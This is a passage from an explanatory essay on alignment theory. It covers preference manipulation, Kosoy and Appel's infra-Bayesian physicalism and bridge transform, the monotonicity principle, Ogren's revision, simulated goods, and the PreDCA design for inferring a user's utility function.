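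An obvious answer is to accept some changes and reject others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose answers about who should receive a kidney changed over time. If they changed their minds through deliberation, an AI system should probably follow their later answers. If their preferences are still forming, it should keep asking until they settle, then follow them. If they prefer to think each case through afresh because the stakes are so high, it could follow their present answers and point out the inconsistencies.

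This line is hard to draw from the preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob look desirable. For example, Mara could take Bob's place, with modern medicine replacing the conspiracy theories. She would dislike the first lesson and be glad of the later ones, and the numbers would be identical. Her case differs from Bob's because medicine is true and the conspiracy theories are not, so the helper must judge the cause of the change as well as her approval of it.

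Another proposal, which Demski attributes to Stuart Armstrong, is for the helper to plan as though its actions could not manipulate the person. The helper would need to know which influences count as manipulation, and its plans could stop making sense. If Sally and Ben are equally suggestible and hear the same remark, but the helper has to treat Sally as immune, it will plan for them to react differently even though they will react alike.

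Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is a fixed target to protect. They cite evidence that people form their preferences partly in response to being asked about them. For instance, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the figures are equivalent. The current Mara may have no settled view about painkillers and cures until somebody asks, and the wording of the question may influence her answer. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge a system by how it shapes preferences over time, including whether the person endorses the result on reflection. This describes people better than a fixed target does, but it doesn't settle whose endorsement counts when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

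Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of choosing whose standards count and find faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows a helper to act only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to having no helper. Sending help to Mara's brother passes, because it raises both his chance of being well and her chance of a cheerful letter from 0.6 to 0.9. Forging a letter fails if it costs her any money, because a Mara who wants her brother well gets nothing in return. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

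## Utility over the computations that the universe runs

A helper that tries to find out what Mara wants still needs a domain for the possible answers. In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a new one, the computations that the universe runs. A program could in principle calculate how her brother's body changes from day to day. On their view, Mara wants the universe to be running such a program, one in which he is well, and she doesn't care what physical stuff runs it. In their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, agents describe the universe from outside and then look for themselves in it.

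### Two reasons not to translate physics into values

Kosoy's fixed model for a learner comes with maps from each theory's states to the states Mara cares about. Kosoy and Appel (2021) considered maps like these, from each possible physics to one fixed ontology of value, but rejected them because of how they interact with a preference for simple hypotheses.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes a similar problem. Suppose an AI system states all its hypotheses in terms of what its camera will show, and someone throws a towel over the camera. The system might consider the hypothesis that the constants of physics change whenever every pixel is black. A physicist would think this absurd, because the laws of nature don't depend on one particular camera. But "every pixel is black" is a very short description for this system, so a simplicity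 prior hardly penalises the hypothesis.

The same thing happens if every hypothesis has to include a map to the things an agent values. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red. This law is hugely complicated to state in terms of particles, but it takes only a few more bits once the map has defined paperclips.

Their other reason involves hostile beings in universes that may not exist. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 100 bits to specify which arrangements of particles are paperclips. In another possible universe, a powerful being could arrange microscopic particles into an easily readable copy of our world's paperclips, so that 10 bits would be enough to identify the paperclips in the copy. If the two hypotheses were otherwise equally simple and made the same predictions, the agent would favour the false one by 2⁹⁰ to 1. The being could then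 influence what the agent does by choosing what happens to the copy.

The paperclip argument is more convincing, because the other also requires the agent to take seriously what beings in merely possible universes would do. Both arguments give a designer reason to avoid such maps, but they aren't evidence about what Mara wants. She could have such a map in her head even if it made her vulnerable to strange hypotheses.

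### From physical states to running programs

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the output of every program under consideration. Each hypothesis may describe the physical state in its own ontology. Kosoy and Appel call a list of outputs for all the programs a computational universe. For example, one computational universe has 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, and another has 42. The list also includes an output for any program that never stops, which is harmless because nobody will ever observe anything that contradicts it.

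The belief is joint because physics can depend on the answers. If someone types a sum into a working calculator, the screen will show the number on the correct answer sheet, whichever sheet that is. The agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of one exact probability for every combination, and judge each act by the worst case, as in Kosoy's other work.

The next step is to work out which programs the universe runs. Kosoy tells Filan that the test is whether the physical world would look different if a program's output were different. If it would look the same, we have no reason to think the universe runs the program. If the two outputs lead to physical worlds that never coincide, the universe certainly runs it.

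The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a hypothesis about answer sheets y and physical states x, and adds a third item, the set α of answer sheets that the physical world fails to tell apart. If every sheet in α has the same answer for a program, the universe runs that program. The transform allows a distribution over y, α and x if it meets two conditions:

- The true answer sheet y is always in α.
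- Take any rule for replacing y with another answer sheet, and discard the cases where the new sheet falls outside α. What remains, ignoring α, must still fit the original hypothesis.

The second condition means that physics has to look the same under every answer sheet in α.

Suppose there is only one program, and its output is 0 or 1. A light comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if it is 1. The agent has no idea which number the program outputs.

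| Light | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Most that can count as "not run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the universe doesn't run the program, the output can't affect the light. The "not run" cases must therefore fit both columns, so each row can contribute at most the smaller of its two probabilities. Together, these cases have a probability of at most 0.4, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6. For example, a machine could ignore the program 40 percent of the time and turn the light on in three quarters of those cases. The rest of the time, it runs the program and turns the light on if the output is 0. The light is then on with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 0, and 0.3 otherwise.

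The last step is to define utility as a function U(y, α), where y is the true answers and α is what the physical world reveals about them. The physical state x is no longer an input, so an agent that replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model of physics keeps the same utility function. Two agents with different senses can also have the same utility function, so a helper could in principle have exactly Mara's without seeing what she sees.

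A commenter asked what the physical states contributed if utility ignored them. Kosoy answered that they help determine the agent's prior and were never meant to solve the problem of identifying an ontology. Kosoy added that the theory solves that problem by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. The mathematics therefore can't show that people's values range over those facts.

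### Whether there is a fact about what runs

Philosophers disagree about when a physical object performs a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses what a rock lacks that a computer has, since with enough ingenuity one could label a rock's successive states as the steps of almost any program. Kosoy and Appel have a good answer, which is that the rock doesn't run the program because it would look the same whatever the program's output was. However, their test is permissive in other cases. Someone who lays out 63 stones in a 7 by 9 grid counts as having calculated 7 × 9, because they have made the world depend on it.

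Schweizer (2019) argues instead, in *Computation in Physical Systems*, that computational descriptions are interpretations people adopt for practical purposes. If so, the universe has no single list of running programs for a utility function to range over.

Kosoy and Appel raise a similar worry themselves. If an agent's hypothesis already includes the answer to a calculation, the bridge transform counts that answer as one the physical world reveals, so which computations run seems to depend on what the agent knows. They reply that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned the answer, the answer is physically recorded. This reply works for the agent's own knowledge, but they leave open whether two agents with different hypotheses must eventually agree about which computations run. A helper that shares Mara's utility function would need to agree with her about this.

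### How to write a want as a program

The simplest case is a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences. Its own source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations as input and gives the next action as output. If the universe runs this program on a history that ends in a red room, the agent has experienced a red room. Kosoy and Appel turn a utility function u over complete lives into one over computations:

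U = max over experienced histories h of [min over complete lives d that begin with h of u(d)]

Suppose a full life lasts two days and is worth 9 if the second day goes well and 2 if it goes badly. If the agent dies after the first day, the universe has run only that day, so the formula uses the worst case for the second and gives 2. If another copy of the agent lives through a good second day, the formula gives 9, because it uses the value for the best-off copy.

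The number of copies that have the same experience makes no difference to this kind of utility. Kosoy tells Filan that the number isn't well defined. Two servers running the same AI program in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many copies one computer runs if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires.

Other agents care about things outside themselves. One might want gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid of live and dead cells. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. The relevant programs calculate a cell's later state from an earlier patch of the grid. After t steps, a cell depends on a square of 2t + 1 cells a side, which is 441 cells after ten steps. A piece of the grid's history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that its cells depended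 on, and if the universe runs the programs that calculate the later cells from the earlier ones. The agent gets its utility from the best real piece, assuming the worst about the rest of the grid. Its utility is the same whether the game runs on a laptop or somebody works it out with pebbles.

Diamonds work in much the same way, because a theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton with more complicated rules. The designer picks a theory in which diamonds are well defined, and a possible history counts as real if the universe runs the computation of how it unfolds. Kosoy and Appel say the theory could be classical or quantum. The classical and quantum definitions of a diamond might pick out the same things in our universe and different things in another, and neither is the right one. They don't yet know how to handle theories that include chance.

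The choice may matter even in our universe. Real carbon follows classical equations only approximately, but a computer can simulate them exactly. An agent that defines diamonds strictly by those equations might therefore count simulated diamonds but not real ones. Kosoy and Appel would leave parts of the theory unspecified so that a range of behaviour fits it. This helps if the range includes real carbon, but someone has to choose the range.

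For people, they suggest that the brain implicitly contains a "theory of people", which covers persons and how they interact. Mara's utility would then depend on whether the universe runs the life of a brother who is well. She can still want this after a forger has cut her off from all news of him, which wasn't possible when her utility ranged over instrumental states. She can also want her life insurance to pay out, because his life continues after hers ends. But the theory of people is much further from a real program than the rules of the Game of Life are, and nobody has written out even a small part of it.

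### Why more is never worse

The bridge transform sets only an upper limit on the weight of "not run". In the example of the light, that weight can be anything from 0 to 0.4. An agent that gets 1 if the universe runs the program and 0 if not is therefore guaranteed an expected utility of at least 0.6. An agent with the opposite utilities is guaranteed only 0, because in the worst case the program is certain to run.

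An agent can become certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of physics might leave something out. There could be a second light, too small for anyone to have noticed, that also depends on the program. Kosoy suggests to Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might miss some deeper layer that encodes suffering people.

Kosoy and Appel call the result the monotonicity principle. For the same answer sheet, an outcome never gets worse because the universe runs more computations. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires

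U(neither) ≤ U(red only) ≤ U(both)

and the same with green in place of red. It doesn't settle whether red is better than green.

If a designer enters a utility function that breaks the rule, the agent acts on the nearest one that obeys it. The value of each outcome becomes the lowest value among that outcome and all those in which more is running. Suppose an agent likes red rooms and hates green ones:

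| What the universe runs | Value the designer enters | Value the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 |
| Red only | 4 | −1 |
| Green only | −5 | −5 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The agent prefers experiencing both rooms to not existing, although not existing would be better for it according to the values the designer entered.

Under a monotonic utility function, the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. Most people disagree. They can imagine lives that would be better never started, and Mara might prefer that her brother die peacefully rather than live for years in agony. A monotonic function can still rank a healthy life above an agonised one when the universe runs one or the other, but it can't rank no life at all above the agonised one.

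### The authors' four responses

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel gave four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- Perfect physicalist agents must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution never required people to stop seeing their own minds as special, so humans may need a different theory.
- Something is wrong with the formalism. One could keep only the distributions that put as much weight as possible on "not run", but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
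- Nobody can be sure what follows death, because each agent's death is its first. Someone who seems to prefer death to a bad life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct, however odd its consequences.

The response about death treats a preference as a belief, and it doesn't fit people who are sure that death is the end and would still choose it over torture. It fits Mara's wish for her brother even less, since she would want his pain to stop whether or not she expected anything to follow. Accepting the consequences would be a decision about how to build an agent, but it is false as a description of what people want. Only the first two responses remain, and both amount to the claim that the 2021 theory doesn't describe human preferences.

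Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm an AI system would do if it followed a monotonic version of its user's utility function. It would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but they point out that plans have probably already failed badly if those are the only options. It might also create separate worlds and count only the best. They see little incentive for this with one user, but more if the system has to compromise between several users. For example, it might build one world for Alice and another for Bob, and overlook atrocities against Bob in Alice's world.

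### The conservative bridge transform

In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Kosoy had worked out. It starts from the old bridge transform and keeps only the distributions in which the physical world contains as little information as possible about the answers, along with what is needed to make them a consistent hypothesis. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program doesn't run unless there is a reason it must.

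In the example of the light, the weight on "not run" is now exactly 0.4. The agent that wants the program to run can still count on 0.6, and the agent that wants it not to run can count on 0.4 instead of 0. A utility function can therefore treat some computations as bad. It can also consider every copy of a selfish agent, whereas the old theory considered only the best-off copy.

The new theory still restricts what an agent can believe. For example, the agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe calculates 7 × 9. If one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the universe must be running the first program too. Ogren proves that mixtures of valid hypotheses are valid, and that the new transform can produce every valid hypothesis.

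Kosoy and Appel described keeping only these extreme distributions as an easy fix in 2021, but warned that it would no longer fit with refinements, where an agent learns more or moves to a more detailed physics. The new version has this problem. Suppose the agent discovers a second light that is on exactly when the program's output is 0. The first light behaves as before, but the two outputs now lead to physical worlds that never coincide, so the weight on "not run" drops to 0. Under the old transform, the agent had allowed any weight from 0 to 0.4, so the discovery only narrows the range, but under the new one it had settled on 0.4, which the discovery contradicts.

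Ogren gives an even simpler example of his own. If a hypothesis leaves open every possible connection between one program and physics, the new transform yields high confidence that there is no connection. If the agent then learns only the program's output, the transform yields the conclusion that the universe runs the program.

This drawback seems acceptable in an account of human preferences. People already assume that a table contains no suffering minds, and they would revise that belief if a better physics gave them a reason. The drawback is more serious for a theory of learning. Under the old transform, any guarantee an agent had in a rough description of physics also held in every finer one. Under the new one, an agent that hopes to avoid some computation has no such assurance. Kosoy still thinks an agent can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, which limits what anyone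 could prove about it.

Other work also needs to be revised. Kosoy has sketched how to describe quantum mechanics in the theory, but several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle. No one has yet proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, with or without the principle, and Ogren considers this the biggest remaining gap.

### A simulated brother

If a theory assigns value only to computations, a perfect simulation of a good thing is worth as much as the thing itself. Kosoy accepted this, telling Filan that for a computationalist "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan asked about a classical universe in which a computer simulates a quantum one, and a quantum universe in which a computer simulates a classical one. Kosoy agreed that her agents couldn't prefer either universe if both ran the same computations.

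This goes further than Chalmers's claim that virtual objects are real, because someone can agree that a virtual diamond is a real pattern in a computer and still want a physical one that can cut glass.

Part of that difference is easy to capture. A person who wants a diamond for a ring cares about a process that includes her finger, the ring and her friends' reactions. A simulated diamond in a distant computer is not part of that process. Similarly, Mara can want a world in which she and her brother write to each other, which a sealed-off simulation of him alone would not provide.

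But Mara also wants her brother to be well even if she never hears from him again. Suppose a company offers to simulate him in perfect health, in enough detail that the simulation runs the same computation he would if he were healthy. The table compares two utility functions. The first gives 1 if the universe runs his life in good health. The second does the same but also subtracts 1 if the universe runs his life in illness.

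| Act | Only his health counts | His illness counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Send help | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Buy the simulation | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Do both | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With the first function, Mara buys the simulation and has no reason to send help as well, so the company plays the same role as the forger. The second function breaks the monotonicity principle, so it needs Ogren's version of the theory. It is an improvement because it ranks help above the simulation. However, it still gives her a reason to buy the simulation after she has sent help, in case her brother stays ill. Many people would say the simulation does nothing for him.

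Simulation also gives empty concepts something to refer to. Humours don't exist, but a programmer could simulate a man whose humours are in balance. A computer could also simulate contented ghosts for the woman who honours her ancestors. If these women's utility functions range over computations that follow their old theories, the simulations give them what they want, though almost nobody in their position would agree.

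A computationalist could reply that Mara has no good reason to prefer one instance of her brother to another. The argument about thick wires shows that counting copies is harder than it seems, but not that she can't care about the particular man she grew up with. If she added their shared childhood to the program, a simulation that included the childhood would also qualify. Kosoy and Appel mention that one might design a utility function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", but they don't construct one.

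The claim that simulated goods are equal to real ones follows from the choice of domain, so a person doesn't have to accept it. If Mara understands the company's offer and still refuses it, that is evidence that her utility function has a different domain.

Computationalism fits people's concerns better when a simulation contains suffering. If a doctor's computer modelled her brother's illness so exactly that the model felt his pain, many people would think she had done something wrong. Researchers call this mindcrime. Ogren points out that an agent can often avoid it by using rough methods that predict pain without running the whole computation. But an agent under the monotonicity principle could never count the simulated pain as bad, so it would have no reason to use these methods to avoid it. Ogren adds that too much fear of mindcrime could stop an agent from running the experiments it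 needs to learn.

### Finding the user and the user's utility

Kosoy has used the theory to design a helper that works out for itself whom to help and what that person wants. She first called the design PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls it Physicalist Superimitation, where superimitation means pursuing the same goals as somebody else, but more effectively. The design is still informal.

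The helper first uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, and then looks for agents among them. A program G looks like an agent with utility function U if it does much better by U than most other ways of acting would, and if U is simple:

score = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as G) − K(U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. If only one random policy in a million does as well as G, the first term is about 20 bits, and if describing U takes 10 bits, the score is about 10. As in Oesterheld's method, a goal tailored to one object, such as being exactly this table, gains nothing because its description is so long.

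The score depends heavily on what "random" means. A commenter on PreDCA supposed that every sequence of actions was equally likely. If Mara makes N yes-or-no choices, only one sequence in 2ᴺ matches hers exactly. Let B be the number of bits it takes to describe her brain. The utility function "act exactly as this brain would" then scores about N − B, which is high once she has made enough choices. Kosoy instead makes simple policies more likely. A random policy then matches Mara's with a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴮ, so the first term falls from N to at most about B, and the score is at most about zero. In the 2023 article, she expects contrived utility functions to fail for this reason.

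The helper also has to identify its user. In PreDCA, it looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented its existence by acting differently. The 2023 article adds that the helper could start up in a room with its user, where each quickly affects what the other sees. No other agent would be in such a tight causal loop with it so early. This is meant to rule out animals, distant aliens and the helper's own descendants.

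Once the helper has found Mara's program, it knows more about her than a friend who has watched her for twenty years, because the program specifies what she would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. If the program specifies that she would refuse a forger, a utility function over letters scores badly, even if no forger has ever approached her. The helper would also know how she would react to learning that nobody has humours.

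The helper serves Mara as she was before it began to influence her. This has the usual benefit of protecting her against manipulation and the drawback of serving an earlier self. If she would react differently to the same medical facts depending on who explained them, her program contains all of those reactions and doesn't determine which one the helper should follow.

Kosoy also points out that the helper can infer a person's utility function precisely only if the person already pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves little to improve. If the person makes many mistakes, errors in the inferred function could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She hopes to avoid this problem by giving the helper better senses and faster computers than the person has, so that it can help even someone who makes almost no mistakes.

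Some people doubt that humans have utility functions. She replies that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good for us already assumes that we have fairly definite values. She compares a utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair defence of using an approximation, but it doesn't show that the approximation should range over computations.

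### Do humans fit the framework?

Kosoy has doubts about whether humans are physicalist agents. Physicalist agents see nothing special about their own position in the universe, whereas people took centuries to accept that the Earth isn't at its centre and are still confused about free will. People also find the monotonicity principle very counterintuitive. She says this is a problem for superimitation, which would be looking for the wrong kind of utility function if humans are a different kind of agent. The 2023 article now includes a note that there is a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to monotonicity, which removes one of her reasons for doubt but not the others.

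Another sceptic told Kosoy that the theory was a plausible guess rather than a solution. It gives consistent answers to philosophical questions, but the critic couldn't use it to resolve any of their own confusions, such as whether a person who drinks alcohol starts to run a different algorithm. The critic was also unwilling to believe that the universe contains a list of program outputs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replied that she judges a philosophical claim mainly by whether it leads to an elegant theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. She thinks explanations of why people have certain intuitions depend on messy details of human psychology.

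Her standard makes sense for a theory of ideal agents, but it is less suitable for finding out what Mara wants, which depends on the messy details of Mara's psychology. The question about alcohol also matters in practice, because a helper that looks for Mara's program has to know whether she is still running it after two glasses of wine.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism. She now thinks it rejects physicalism in one sense, because under it a physical theory is meaningless without beliefs about computations.

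Kosoy has also suggested a variant for the case where humans aren't physicalists. Here the helper treats its user's point of view as special, but not its own. Each hypothesis includes a map from the physical world to the user's actions and observations, and the helper's utility function can range over the user's history with no monotonicity requirement. This brings back the maps that Kosoy and Appel set out to avoid, and the helper might come to believe that its user lives in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't count that belief as misalignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. But a utility function over Mara's history alone would again give her no reason to care whether the insurer pays her brother after her death. Kosoy says the variant could be extended to users who care about things they can't observe, and that it could combine the user's history with facts about computations.
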